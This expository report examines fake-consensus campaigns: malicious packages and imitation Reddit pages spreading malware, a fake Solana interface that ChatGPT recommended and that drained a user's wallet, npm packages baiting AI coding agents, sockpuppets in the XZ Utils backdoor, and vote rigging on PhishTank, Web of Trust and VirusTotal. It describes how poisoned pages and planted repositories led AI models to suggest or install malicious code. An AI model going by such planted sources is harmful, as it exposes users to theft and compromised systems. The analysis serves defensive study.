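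Sonatype's scanner examined the package itself, so the posts didn't affect its result. The code was also better evidence of authorship than the accounts. Several packages from 2023 had the same description as pytoileur, hid a command behind a long run of blank space in the same way, or fetched their malware from similar addresses. Sonatype lists 26 packages, including pytoileur, that it considers part of one campaign.

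### Staged threads on imitation Reddit pages

In January 2025 crep1x, a researcher at the security company Sekoia, published a list of web pages that imitated Reddit and the file-sharing service WeTransfer. Fox News reported in *From Captcha to catastrophe. How fake verification pages are spreading malware* that the list had 529 fake Reddit pages and 407 fake WeTransfer pages.

Each fake Reddit page showed a conversation in which one user asked for help finding a program, a second posted a WeTransfer link, and a third thanked the second. SC Media says the questioner gave the thanks, so some pages may have had two characters instead of three. The link led to a fake WeTransfer page and a password-protected archive containing Lumma Stealer, a program sold to criminals for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

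These pages were on imitation sites, not on Reddit itself. Their addresses contained "reddit" followed by a few digits and letters, and ended in .org, .net or .pw rather than .com. Reddit's moderators therefore had no posts to delete or accounts to ban. The usernames were text that the operator had typed into his own web page, so there was no posting history or lockstep behaviour to find.

By hosting the fake threads himself, the operator also prevented honest users from adding warnings. Anyone on Stack Overflow could have replied to EstAYA G with a warning, and users of the real Reddit can do the same when someone promotes a product.

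The operator couldn't use Reddit's own address, so this is the easiest of the three campaigns for software to detect. A program can instantly compare an address with reddit.com. People are easier to fool, partly because the pages had valid security certificates, according to Centripetal's *Lumma Stealer Distributed Through Fake Reddit Domains*, so browsers displayed the usual padlock. The padlock means only that the connection is encrypted, so a site that doesn't belong to Reddit can display it too.

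Crep1x did not know how victims reached the pages, but another researcher, who had come across the campaign in late December, found that one page could be reached from a Google search result through a notebook on Google's Colab service. A search agent could have found the page this way, although nobody has reported that one did. The agent probably would not have reached the fake WeTransfer page, because SC Media reports that the sites sent visitors there only if they used Windows and had a residential network address. An AI company's servers normally would not meet those conditions.

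AI assistants don't always check web addresses well, even though doing so is easy. In 2025, Netcraft, a company that finds and removes fraudulent websites, published *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*. It describes how Netcraft asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the login page of the bank Wells Fargo. The top link went to an imitation on Google Sites, where anyone can publish a page for free. The imitation had no staged conversation or invented users to vouch for it.

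### The fake Solana interface

Netcraft also describes a campaign that used many more fake accounts. The operator created SolanaApis, a web service that posed as a programming interface for Solana, a blockchain (a shared public ledger) on which people trade cryptocurrency. When other people's programs sent trading requests to SolanaApis, their transactions went to the operator's wallet.

The operator promoted the interface with blog tutorials, forum questions and answers, and dozens of GitHub repositories. Several invented developers shared Moonshot-Volume-Bot, a trading program that contained the fake interface. Their accounts had biographies, profile pictures, social media pages and a believable record of programming work. In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) trace the interface's documentation beyond GitHub to Medium, the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and Postman,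 where developers publish and test interfaces.

Most of the simple checks that work on the other two campaigns fail here. The posts came from different usernames, so grouping them by username would not have linked them. They were also on the real sites, so their addresses were genuine. The accounts had more history than EstAYA G's, and an investigator would have needed to compare their activity across several platforms to see that they were connected.

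Netcraft found at least five developers who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects. Some of those projects showed signs that their developers had used AI coding tools, including Cursor. Netcraft inferred, rather than observed, that the operator designed the accounts to be picked up when AI companies collect training data, and that developers got the code from AI suggestions.

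Both conclusions are plausible, but the evidence is weak. A programmer who uses Cursor can still copy code from GitHub by hand, and a profile picture is at least as useful for reassuring a human visitor. Netcraft also claims that the malicious code is now returning to AI training data through the victims' projects. AI companies train on public code, but Netcraft does not identify any model that learned the interface from those five projects.

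### ChatGPT's recommendation of the interface

A case from November 2024 provides better evidence of AI involvement. A user asked ChatGPT for a program to buy a cryptocurrency token, and later published the whole conversation. Chen and colleagues recount that ChatGPT first wrote code for the wrong blockchain, then a harmless general script for Solana. When the user specified the trading site pump.fun, ChatGPT produced code that sent requests to SolanaApis. The code included the user's private key, the secret that gives full control over a wallet. It also contained errors, which the user fixed over several rounds with ChatGPT's help. Within 30 minutes of running the final version, he had lost about $2,500.

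GitHub quickly removed a fraudulent repository after the victim reported it, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*. But Chen and colleagues found the operation still active in August 2025, at a slightly different address.

ChatGPT's recommendation of the interface probably didn't depend on several sources agreeing. Chen and colleagues' explanation requires only one page. The fake documentation used almost the same words as the user's request, and no genuine page matched as closely because pump.fun had no official trading interface. Legitimate services existed, but they took more work to use and never asked for private keys. Publishing the documentation on several platforms would have made it more likely to reach a model, but that is a different advantage from appearing to have independent support. Chen and colleagues attribute the incident to contaminated training data, though they don't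 establish how the address reached the model.

To check whether the incident was isolated, the researchers had language models read known scam pages and write ordinary programming requests that those pages might answer. They then gave the requests to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3. About 4.2% of the resulting programs contained a malicious address, and 2,029 malicious domains appeared in the output of all four models, even though the models came from three different companies.

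Chen and colleagues took 1,377 of the requests that had led every model in the first test to produce malicious addresses and tried them on seven other models released in 2025. Each produced malicious addresses for between 12.9% and 47.3% of the requests. Neither test shows how often programmers encounter scams in normal use, because the requests were modelled on scam pages. The models in both tests are also well behind current ones.

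### Which checks would have helped

Without web search, GPT-4o produced malicious addresses 50% of the time on the 1,377 requests. When Chen and colleagues gave it web search and told it to check the safety of every address, the rate fell to 29%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of searching from that of the instruction, or show whether planted pages had vouched for the malicious addresses it still produced.

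General moderation filters caught few of the malicious programs. OpenAI's flagged none of 3,452, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8%. This is not very surprising, because code that sends a request to a scammer can look just like code that sends one to an honest company, differing only in who controls the address.

Chen and colleagues recommend extracting every address from the finished code and looking it up in databases of known scams. This check requires few resources, and it would have caught every malicious address in their results, but only because they used the same kind of database to decide which addresses were malicious. Their figures therefore can't show how many scams the check would miss. It would certainly miss some, because the models produced malicious domains that were not on the researchers' initial scam lists, and one of those lists has since added 62 of them.

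A rule against sending private keys to any outside service would have stopped the theft, with no need for a database. But it would not have helped the victims of pytoileur or the fake Reddit pages, because installing a program was enough to compromise them.

### Packages for AI coding agents

The best-documented campaign of this kind from 2026 is PromptMink. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes more than 300 versions of 60 packages published over seven months, mainly on npm, the JavaScript counterpart of PyPI. Pezo attributes them to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea.

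The operators divided the packages into bait and payload. A bait package offered functions for cryptocurrency programmers and contained no malicious code of its own. It imported many other packages. Most of these were popular and genuine, but a few were payload packages that stole passwords and keys. When npm removed one payload package on 7 October 2025, the operators published identical code under a new name the same day and soon updated the bait to import it. The bait kept whatever reputation it had built, much as Stargazer Goblin's starred pages stayed online when GitHub banned the accounts that hosted the malware.

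Pezo found two users of the bait packages, and both cases involved AI. In January 2026 a bot on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, wrote that one of the packages had a function it needed to create a cryptocurrency token. On 28 February, a change that lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author brought the malicious code into an automated trading project.

This is stronger evidence than the signs of Cursor that Netcraft found, because it connects an AI model to the exact change that caused the damage. It doesn't show whether Claude found and chose the package itself or a developer named it and had Claude write the code.

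Pezo goes further and writes that the packages deceived AI agents more successfully than people. He suggests that agents may have been the real targets, partly because the README files praise the packages heavily. Two cases are too few to support that comparison. They may also be unrepresentative, because an agent that posts about its work or signs its changes is easier to find than a programmer who installs a package without telling anyone.

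In PromptMink, the publishers praised their own packages, so it was not planted agreement in the strict sense. They may not have needed anyone else to vouch for the packages, because an agent that chooses a package by how well its documentation fits the task can be misled by the documentation alone.

Other operators in 2026 did invent supporters. The security company Straiker investigated a malicious copy of a program that connects AI assistants to data from the Oura health ring. The operators had created fake forks and fake contributors for it. SOC Prime's *SmartLoader Clones the Oura Ring MCP to Stage a Supply-Chain Attack* reports at least five fabricated GitHub profiles and says the operators also submitted the malicious copy to registries of such programs. A registry listing can look like another independent source, even though the operators submitted it themselves.

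Techzine reports on a larger campaign, which its discoverers call AgentBaiting. Its repositories had extensive documentation and fake star and fork counts, and they appeared in hundreds of public catalogues of AI tools. In controlled tests, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude suggested several of the malicious repositories when asked for relevant tools. These tests show that the problem persists in models released after 2024. Measuring how much the stars and catalogue entries contributed would require repeating the tests on repositories without them.

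In at least one case, an assistant recommended malware that had no such support. In February 2026 a user searched Bing for a Windows version of OpenClaw, a popular personal AI assistant, and Bing's AI answer linked directly to a malicious installer on GitHub. Huntress' *Malware, from the Outside!* (2026) concludes that hosting the malware on GitHub was enough to get it recommended. The GitHub account that hosted it was created in September 2025 and had no public activity until 30 January 2026. Requiring several independent sources might have stopped this recommendation. Reading the repository's code would not have, because the code was mostly genuine, copied from a project by the internet company Cloudflare, and unrelated to the program offered for download.

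GitHub removed the malicious repositories within eight hours of Huntress reporting them. A day after the original installer was removed, a new account posted an imitation.

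## Invented users in the XZ Utils backdoor

Bought stars and forum answers are meant for anyone who reads them. In the XZ Utils case, messages under names that were probably invented went to a few programmers with the authority to approve a piece of software or pass it on to others.

XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files. It comes with Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu, which are Linux distributions, or operating systems assembled largely from free software. Lasse Collin began designing its file format with others in 2005 and became the project's only core maintainer, the person who decides which changes go in and publishes each release. In February 2024 Collin's new co-maintainer, who used the name Jia Tan, hid a backdoor in XZ. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reports that the backdoor would have let the attacker run any command on an affected server without logging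 in.

### Pressure on the maintainer

Jia Tan sent a first contribution, a harmless settings file, to the project's mailing list, xz-devel, on 29 October 2021. The patches (proposed code changes) that followed also look harmless in retrospect. In April 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the list that Collin had not yet accepted one of them. Cox dates the first complaint to 22 April, three days after Jia Tan sent the patch, but message headers in *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, published on Securelist by the security company Kaspersky, give the date as 27 April. Either way, the complaint was exaggerated, because Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's patches.

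On 19 May a second newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologized the same day for being slow and wrote that Jia Tan might have "a bigger role in the future". On 7 June Kumar said there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. On 21 June Ens expressed sympathy but added that "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over either the Java version or the main one. Eight days later Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already". By the end of December Jia Tan could add code to the project directly, and in March 2023 published a release for the first time.

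Ens claimed to speak for a whole community, and Collin had no easy way to check. XZ had a huge number of users, but hardly any of them wrote to the mailing list, so much of the opinion Collin could see came from two complainers.

Cox concludes that the pressure worked. It probably helped, but the dates leave some room for doubt. Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, when he had received only Kumar's first complaints and a fairly polite question from Ens. The harshest messages came in June. Jia Tan was also doing useful work that Collin had no time for, which might eventually have earned the position without help from Kumar and Ens. In *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), a discussion among Debian developers, Russ Allbery points out that by sharing the work, Collin did exactly what people advise overworked maintainers to do.

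### The request to Debian

A third name, Hans Jansen, appeared in June 2023 with two patches that made XZ choose the fastest available method for one of its calculations. Collin accepted them, and Jansen then disappeared for nine months. The backdoor later depended on these patches.

Jia Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024 and released it the next day in version 5.6.0. Debian took that version into unstable, its development edition, on 26 February. Cox records no lobbying for it, so Jia Tan's standing as a maintainer was apparently enough to get it accepted. The backdoor caused errors in Valgrind, a tool for finding memory faults, and on 9 March Jia Tan released version 5.6.1 to stop them.

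Jansen then returned to get this second version into Debian. On 17 March he submitted the change to Debian's code server as *Update to upstream 5.6.1* (2024), and on 25 March he asked on the bug tracker for someone to upload it. About a day later, an account named krygorin4545 reported the same Valgrind errors and asked for the new version. Another account, misoeater91, agreed within two and a half hours and ended with "Thanks Hans!" Twenty minutes later, Thorsten Glaser, a Debian contributor, objected that someone who did not maintain the package should not make such a large change. The next day krygorin4545 asked, "can this just be fixed?"

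According to Debian's changelog, Sebastian Andrzej Siewior imported version 5.6.1 that same evening and took over the package. His upload closed Jansen's request, but the record does not show whether the two supporting accounts influenced him.

Those accounts made largely true claims about the software. The backdoor had caused real Valgrind errors, and Jia Tan had designed the new version to remove them. A Debian developer who checked the claims would have confirmed them and still installed the backdoor.

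krygorin4545 also argued that Fedora had fixed the problem weeks earlier. Fedora's decision was not independent support, however, because Jia Tan had been emailing Richard Jones, who works on Fedora at Red Hat, since 27 February to get the new XZ accepted there. On 28 March Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to take version 5.6.1 and mentioned that Debian already had it. An AI assistant that looked into version 5.6.1 that day could have cited satisfied users, two distributions and a maintainer with years of good work. Most of this support came from Jia Tan, from probable sockpuppets, or from distributions that one or the other had lobbied. Murray (2024), in *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)*, turned the request down within a day because Debian had by then withdrawn the version.

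### How strong the evidence of sockpuppets is

Five accounts besides Jia Tan's came under suspicion. Much of the evidence comes from Boehs's *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor* (2024) and The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* (2024).

| Account | What it was used for | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Jigar Kumar | Six complaints to Collin, April to June 2022 | No known activity elsewhere or afterwards |
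| Dennis Ens | Pressure on Collin, May and June 2022 | No known activity outside XZ discussions, but returned in 2024 |
| Hans Jansen | Code that the backdoor used, June 2023; request to Debian, March 2024 | Debian account created the week of the request |
| krygorin4545 | Support for Jansen, 26 and 27 March 2024 | Encryption key created two days before joining the discussion |
| misoeater91 | Support for Jansen, 26 March 2024 | Little earlier activity |

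Most of these traces are weak on their own. All five email addresses combine a name and a number, but so do many real people's. Some people open a new address just to write to a mailing list, and The Intercept notes that a recent encryption key can belong to an older address. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the addresses from 2022 did not appear even in data breaches, which is more unusual for an address in regular use. But neither Cox nor Boehs compares the accounts with other people who wrote to xz-devel, so we can't tell how rare such thin histories were there. Securelist finds similar spelling and grammar mistakes in the messages of Jia Tan, Kumar and Ens, but it gives no measurement, and a few short emails provide little to compare.

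In the same period, an employee of the password-manager company 1Password asked a software project to upgrade to the compromised version. Boehs looked into the company's explanation and concluded that the request, whose timing made it look like part of the campaign, was a coincidence.

The case against Jansen is the strongest because the same otherwise unknown person supplied code that the backdoor needed and then promoted the version that contained the backdoor. Offering faster code or requesting an update would not be suspicious by itself. Boehs adds that after making the request, Jansen's new account submitted similar updates to a few little-used Debian projects, apparently to look like a regular contributor. krygorin4545 and misoeater91 are suspicious mainly because both accounts were new and backed Jansen on the same day.

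It is harder to tell whether Ens was invented. Ens wrote to xz-devel again in March 2024, although accounts of the affair often describe the names from 2022 as vanishing once Jia Tan had control. The Intercept treats this later contact as more pressure for quick updates, but in the 5 March message Ens politely asked when the next Java release was due and why the Java version was slower. The Java version is separate code that did not contain the backdoor. Ens might have been a fake account whose operator wanted to keep Collin busy, or a tactless person who really did use XZ for Java.

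Even if all five accounts were fake, more than one person may have run them. Securelist offers three explanations: a small team ran the whole operation, one individual did, or a team got hold of an honest Jia Tan in early 2024 and the complaints of 2022 were a coincidence. The third is hard to reconcile with Jansen's patches of June 2023, unless those were also a coincidence. Freund (2024), who disclosed the backdoor in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, also thought it unlikely that someone had merely broken into Jia Tan's computer, because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. Jia Tan committed the malicious code outside the account's usual working hours, but this would fit a team, a hurried individual or an intruder.

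Nobody has publicly identified the operator. According to Fortune (2024), a state was probably responsible. Molly, a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation who goes by one name, told The Intercept that nothing yet pointed to a state rather than a criminal group or a single programmer. She thought the accounts fitted the usual pattern of sockpuppets but said this might be a coincidence. Jones, the Fedora developer, thought "Jia Tan" and "Hans Jansen" were almost certainly not real names. Many honest programmers also use pseudonyms, so a false name alone does not make an account a sockpuppet.

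### Too few accounts to count

StarScout's search for lockstep behaviour would have missed the XZ campaign because it requires at least 50 accounts. The campaign's operator, if there was only one, used about six names over more than two years. Two of them, Kumar and Ens, sent the eight known messages that put pressure on Collin in 2022. They had to persuade only him, whereas a seller of stars needs many accounts because two would hardly matter on a repository with thousands of followers.

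The operator used few accounts but put a lot of work into the main one, Jia Tan, which contributed more than 500 patches to several projects. Many of the patches were useful. Unlike a batch of bought stars, the reputation this earned took years to build and would be very hard to replace.

Researchers have since looked for other ways to spot such a campaign. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) divides the attack into three stages: legitimate contributions, growing control and the placing of the backdoor. It treats pressure on the maintainer as a warning sign in the second stage. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) examines whether records of who contributed what can expose a malicious contributor, and states that nobody had yet tried to automate the search for behaviour like Jia Tan's in other projects.

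False alarms are likely to be the main difficulty. Impatient users, a tired maintainer and a helpful newcomer who gains more responsibility are all common in honest projects, and Allbery argued that such a newcomer is usually good news. With only one known attack to study, there is also little evidence of how an attack differs from an honest project.

### A half-second delay

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed the backdoor without investigating these people. He was running small speed tests on a Debian computer and needed it to be otherwise idle. He noticed that the SSH server, which handles remote logins, was using a surprising amount of processor time even when it rejected invalid usernames. A failed login took 0.299 seconds with the old XZ library and 0.807 seconds with the new one. Freund traced the extra time to XZ, remembered an odd Valgrind error from a few weeks earlier,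 and found the hidden code. He told Debian privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day.

Whoever wrote the backdoor designed it to escape inspection. The delay did not appear when Freund first started the SSH server by hand instead of letting the system start it, and the code seemed to detect some debugging tools. One part existed only in the release archives that Jia Tan published, so a reviewer reading the public repository would have missed it. Jia Tan had hidden most of the rest in the repository, inside compressed files that were supposedly for testing. A quick inspection could therefore have given the same false reassurance as the sandbox tests of the Minecraft malware.

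The Valgrind errors were also a genuine symptom of the backdoor, but people treated them as an ordinary bug for about three weeks. They began appearing in Red Hat's distributions on 4 March, in the part of XZ where the backdoor started. On 8 March Jia Tan published a supposed fix, which Cox calls an effective misdirection. Jansen's supporters cited the errors as a reason to upgrade. Nobody had offered Freund an innocent explanation for the slow logins, so he looked for the cause himself.

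Freund caught the backdoor before most distributions had included it in a finished release. It had reached Debian's development editions, Fedora's development version and the Fedora 40 beta. He said the discovery had required "a lot of coincidences". He might well have missed a backdoor that added a delay of a twentieth of a second instead of half a second.

### Warnings at other projects

In April 2024, Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam warned in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* that the XZ backdoor might not be an isolated case. The OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects, had received a series of suspicious emails about one of them. According to TechRadar's *More threats against open source software could be coming soon, experts warn*, the emails resembled one another and mentioned similar addresses associated with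 GitHub. The senders urged an update to "address any critical vulnerabilities", a much vaguer reason than the real Valgrind errors krygorin4545 cited. Silicon UK's *Open Source Groups Warn Of Ongoing Attacks* reports that OpenJS gave them no privileged access.

OpenJS noticed a similar pattern at two other JavaScript projects that it does not host, and reported it to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. These reports don't establish that the XZ operator was involved or that the senders intended to plant malware. One expert in DFRLab's panel discussion *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* (2024) suspected that analysts were finding more such attempts because they had learned from XZ where to look, rather than because it had inspired imitators.

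The alert's warning signs for maintainers include persistent approaches from little-known community members and requests from newcomers to become maintainers. Kumar and Ens fit the first sign well, but Jia Tan fits the second less well. In the public messages of 2022, Kumar and Ens asked for a change of maintainer while Jia Tan kept sending patches.

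## Community votes on websites and files: PhishTank, Web of Trust and VirusTotal

Kumar and Ens needed to win over only one maintainer. Some security services rely on many people instead, letting registered users vote on whether a website or file is harmful. Other people look up the result, and so do programs that check links and downloads. Each vote is a user's claim, like a forum post, but the service combines the votes into a score or warning, so an operator with several accounts can make planted agreement part of that score or warning.

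### How PhishTank reaches a verdict

PhishTank collects reports of phishing websites, which imitate banks and other companies to steal passwords. It opened in October 2006, and Cisco's threat research group Talos now runs it. A registered user submits a suspicious address, and other users examine the site and vote on whether it is phishing. According to PhishTank's *FAQ*, the number of votes needed depends on the voters' history but is always more than one. Confirmed addresses go onto a public list that software can query.

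Moore and Clayton (2008) studied voting on PhishTank in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*. Users could see the running tally only after voting, which helped to stop early votes from influencing later ones. The paper also describes two kinds of attacker. A selfish attacker votes down reports about her own phishing sites, while an undermining attacker gets legitimate sites condemned to discredit the service. The selfish attacker's votes are a form of vouching, but if she succeeds, people who look up her site see no praise, only the absence of a warning.

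### Who cast the votes

Moore and Clayton gathered reports on 200,908 addresses submitted to PhishTank between February and September 2007. In 24,254 cases the site went offline before voting finished. The other addresses received 881,511 votes, about five each. The reports and votes came from 3,798 users. The busiest voters each voted more than 100,000 times, while most users voted only a few times. PhishTank's 25 moderators cast 74% of all votes, so all other users together cast little more than one vote per address.

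The number of votes per user followed a power law, meaning that a few users voted vastly more than the typical user. Among users with at least 30 votes, the share with more than x votes was close to (x/30)^(−0.646). By this formula, about 5% of them voted more than 3,000 times and about 1% more than 30,000 times. Many opinions can't be relied on to outweigh a few bad ones when a single account can cast so many of the votes.

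With about five votes per address, a handful of fake accounts would probably have been enough to swing a verdict where moderators didn't vote, though Moore and Clayton don't calculate the number. Where moderators did vote, someone running fake accounts would have needed to outnumber them or have votes that carried more weight. Moore and Clayton thought it unlikely that phishers were organized enough to bribe a moderator.

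Voting was also slow. A company whose own employees checked suspicious sites confirmed ordinary phishing sites about 16 hours earlier on average than PhishTank did. Over four weeks, the company also found slightly more of these sites than PhishTank, 8,730 compared with 8,296 after Moore and Clayton removed duplicates.

### Which votes were wrong

Voters rejected only 3% of the reports, and most of those appear to have been honest mistakes, such as reports of ordinary spam. Wrong verdicts were harder to count because PhishTank replaced a reversed decision without keeping a public record of the change. Moore and Clayton found 42 reversals by rechecking the records periodically. In 39 of them, voters had labeled sites as phishing that were not, including eBay's main address, and in the other three they had cleared a phishing site. Twelve of the original decisions had been unanimous. The true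 number of errors is probably higher, since PhishTank reversed a decision only if somebody disputed it.

Inexperienced users made more mistakes. Voters rejected 44% of the addresses submitted by people who reported only one, but 1.2% of those from the most active submitters. The evidence about voting is less direct, because PhishTank published who had voted on each address but not how. Moore and Clayton therefore measured what share of users' votes were on disputed addresses, those with votes on both sides. The share was 14% for users with fewer than 100 votes and 3.7% for the most active.

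Moore and Clayton then looked at 161 users who voted mostly on disputed addresses, and counted how often these users voted on the same address as one another. The count was 413, nearly ninety times what they expected by chance. Sockpuppets would produce this pattern, but they thought it more likely that well-meaning people were making the same mistakes.

Part of the overlap also follows from how the group was chosen. Only about 3% of addresses were disputed, and people who vote mostly within such a small set will often vote on the same addresses. This alone would raise the expected overlap by a factor of roughly 9 to 33, depending on what share of their votes fell on disputed addresses. People also tend to vote on whatever is waiting when they log in. The overlap is therefore weak evidence of collusion.

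### PhishTank in 2026

PhishTank still publishes reports, but it closed registration in 2020 because of abuse and had not reopened it by June 2026. Its home page, *Join the fight against phishing*, still has an invitation to register. In one snapshot of that page, four accounts had submitted 12 of the 15 newest reports, so activity may still be very concentrated. Talos plans a complete rewrite of the service but gives no date.

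The closure is the nearest thing to a documented case of manipulation on PhishTank, but it isn't clear whether the abuse involved rigged votes or something cruder, such as floods of bad reports. Moore and Clayton describe how vote rigging could work but report no instance of it. Closing registration stops an operator from creating new sockpuppets, but it also turns away honest volunteers and doesn't affect accounts he already has or can steal.

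A successful attack on the vote would also have limited effect. According to PhishTank, Talos treats the community's judgment as one of hundreds of sources when it decides whether to block a site for Cisco's customers.

### Web of Trust

Web of Trust (WOT) is a browser add-on launched in 2007 that marks websites red, yellow or green. Users can rate sites that nobody has reported, so favourable ratings can improve a site's score. A WOT representative said on the advice site Ask Leo that a simple average of ratings would be extremely vulnerable to automated attacks. WOT instead gives a new user's ratings little weight and increases that weight if the user rates sites consistently over time. It combines the weighted ratings using Bayesian inference, in which more reliable evidence changes the estimate more.

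Chia and Knapskog (2011), in *Re-evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Web Security*, compared WOT with three automated services and found that it identified bad domains more comprehensively than any of them. This result is more favourable to crowds than Moore and Clayton's, in which the company's list was slightly more complete than PhishTank's. Both studies found that a small share of users made most of the contributions. But Chia and Knapskog also found that WOT had taken several measures against exploitation, and that many users based their ratings on things other people could check.

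The disagreement about coverage is smaller than it looks, because PhishTank and the company were both looking for phishing sites, while WOT's users also warned about scams, illegal pharmacies and misuse of personal information, which the automated services did not assess. A crowd that looks for more kinds of harm will find more bad sites, even if it is no better than a company at recognizing phishing. Wide coverage also does not show that the safeguards would stop a determined operator.

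WOT is still available, although browser stores temporarily removed the add-on after German journalists revealed in 2016 that the company had sold its users' browsing data. According to its help page, *Are Reputations based only on user ratings*, WOT bases its scores mostly on user ratings but also uses trusted sources such as PhishTank. Someone who sees both services flag a site may therefore be counting PhishTank's verdict twice.

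Court orders can also change a score. In 2011 a lawsuit in Florida demanded that WOT remove ratings and comments that warned of phishing scams. The court dismissed the suit, but German courts have ordered some feedback deleted.

### Engine detections and community votes on VirusTotal

VirusTotal shows the results of direct examination and its users' opinions on the same page. According to VirusTotal's *Reports*, the page gives the number of security companies' products that flag the file or address as harmful, such as 44 out of 60, and lists each product's finding below. VirusTotal also runs submitted files in a sandbox and records what they do. The community score combines registered users' votes, giving more weight to voters with a better reputation, and appears in red if negative and green if positive. Users can also leave comments.

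For files, planted votes affect only the community score. For websites, one entry in the apparently technical count of vendor verdicts can also be the result of a vote, because VirusTotal's list of security vendors includes PhishTank.

VirusTotal's *Build your profile & retrieve your API key* says that the score ranges from −100 to 100 and that votes are only one factor in it. The same page encourages software developers to comment on their own programs when an engine has wrongly flagged them. This is reasonable because false alarms harm honest developers, but a malware author can leave the same comment. The page asks commenters for evidence, such as a link to the product's website, which the malware author also controls.

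VirusTotal attaches comments to a particular file and shows them whenever anyone submits that file again. It identifies files by a fingerprint calculated from their contents, so even a small change makes a file count as new. A malware author can escape old warnings by altering the program slightly, but the new version also loses any votes the author planted on the old one.

Votes can differ a lot in weight. In a forum thread called *VirusTotal's Results, "Community" Tab*, a user asks why one anonymous voter had lowered a file's score by 11 points when others could move it by only one. Another user replies that some accounts rank higher than others.

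Whether planted votes matter depends on how people and tools use VirusTotal's results. Palo Alto Networks' *VirusTotal API v3* is the manual for a tool that looks up files automatically. An administrator can set how many highly trusted vendors must flag a file before the tool treats it as malicious, and community votes don't affect that threshold. PhishIndex's *How to Analyze VirusTotal Results*, an informal guide, does count community votes. Under its scoring, a file gets four risk points if at least three engines flag it and loses two if the website that offers it has no detections, which leaves it at two points, or "possibly malicious". A green community score subtracts three more, which makes the file "likely safe" although the engines' findings have not changed.

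VirusTotal's documentation mentions no case of rigged votes or planted comments, and no well-documented public case seems to exist. This is only mildly reassuring, because an outsider who sees a few favourable votes on an obscure file has little to investigate. An assistant that consults VirusTotal should report engine detections separately from community votes, and treat a comment that dismisses a detection as a claim by an unknown person.

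### Earning weight on easy cases

All three services give more weight to voters with a better record. PhishTank's founder, David Ulevitch, defended this in a comment on a blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2006), writing that votes counted for more when they came from people who had used the site longer and more accurately, which helped to prevent gaming. But a record of accurate votes on obvious cases doesn't show how an account will vote when its owner has something to gain.

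The services' descriptions give no formula, so this example uses a simple invented one. The site gives an account with r right votes and w wrong votes a likelihood ratio of (r + 1)/(w + 1), then multiplies the ratios of all accounts that vote the same way. A new account has a ratio of 1, so its vote has no influence.

An operator uses one account to vote correctly on 98 obvious phishing sites, which gives the account a ratio of 99/1, or 99. He then sets up his own phishing site and votes that it is harmless. Three honest users, each with eight right votes and two wrong ones, vote that it is phishing. Each has a ratio of 9/3, or 3, and their ratios multiply to 27. The operator's single vote outweighs theirs by 99 to 27. Starting from even odds, the voting service calculates a 79% probability that the site is harmless.

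If moderators discover the lie and mark the vote as wrong, the account's ratio falls to 99/2, or 49.5, which is still enough to outvote three such users.

| False votes already exposed | Account's ratio | Result against three honest users (27) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | Harmless, 3.7 to 1 |
| 1 | 49.5 | Harmless, 1.8 to 1 |
| 2 | 33 | Harmless, 1.2 to 1 |
| 3 | 24.75 | Phishing, 1.1 to 1 |

The account can therefore win three times before it loses. The result is worse if nobody discovers the first lie, because voters gained reputation when they agreed with the community's judgment and lost it when they disagreed, according to Channel Insider's *Dive into the PhishTank*. Under that rule, the operator's ratio would rise to 100, and each honest user's would fall from 3 to 2.25 even though they had voted correctly.

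Building a good record on PhishTank was easy in 2007 because about 97% of reports were genuine. An account that called everything phishing would have been right about 97 times in 100. Under the invented rule, its ratio would be 98/4, or 24.5, so it would outweigh two of the honest users but not all three. A more selective account could have done better, because 60% of submissions came from a single gang whose addresses had a recognizable form.

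An attacker needs even fewer right votes if they are split between accounts. Because the formula treats accounts as independent voters, five accounts with one right vote each have a combined ratio of 2⁵, or 32, which also beats 27. A site can require a longer record before a vote counts, as PhishTank's developers told Moore and Clayton they did. That requirement would stop the five accounts but not the account with 98 right votes.

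### What the accounts cost

Weighting still makes planted votes harder to produce, because such accounts take time to build and an operator can use each one only a few times. Casting 98 votes at a minute each takes less than two hours, but a rule that also rewards length of membership adds months of waiting. An operator can let many accounts age at once, or steal old ones as Stargazer Goblin did on GitHub, but both take some planning or money.

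The limit on reuse matters more, especially to large operations. The gang behind most of the reports in 2007 used 3,260 domains in eight months. If one account could protect three domains, the gang would have needed nearly 1,100 accounts and more than 100,000 easy votes. That is about 12% of all the votes cast on PhishTank in that period, and somebody would probably have noticed. Weighting therefore offers reasonable protection against routine abuse. It is much weaker against an operator who needs only one site to look clean for one day. Whoever ran the Jia Tan account was similarly able to put years of good work into planting a single backdoor.

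Moore and Clayton considered several stricter rules and found problems with each. Limiting votes per account would hamper the volunteers who contribute most, and someone running fake accounts could get round the limit by creating more. Ignoring everyone with more than 5% invalid submissions would have excluded 44% of submitters and 8,433 genuine reports. They suggested that a service under attack might do best to count only the votes of its trusted moderators. That would restore the central authority that Douceur argued was necessary and leave all the work to the moderators.

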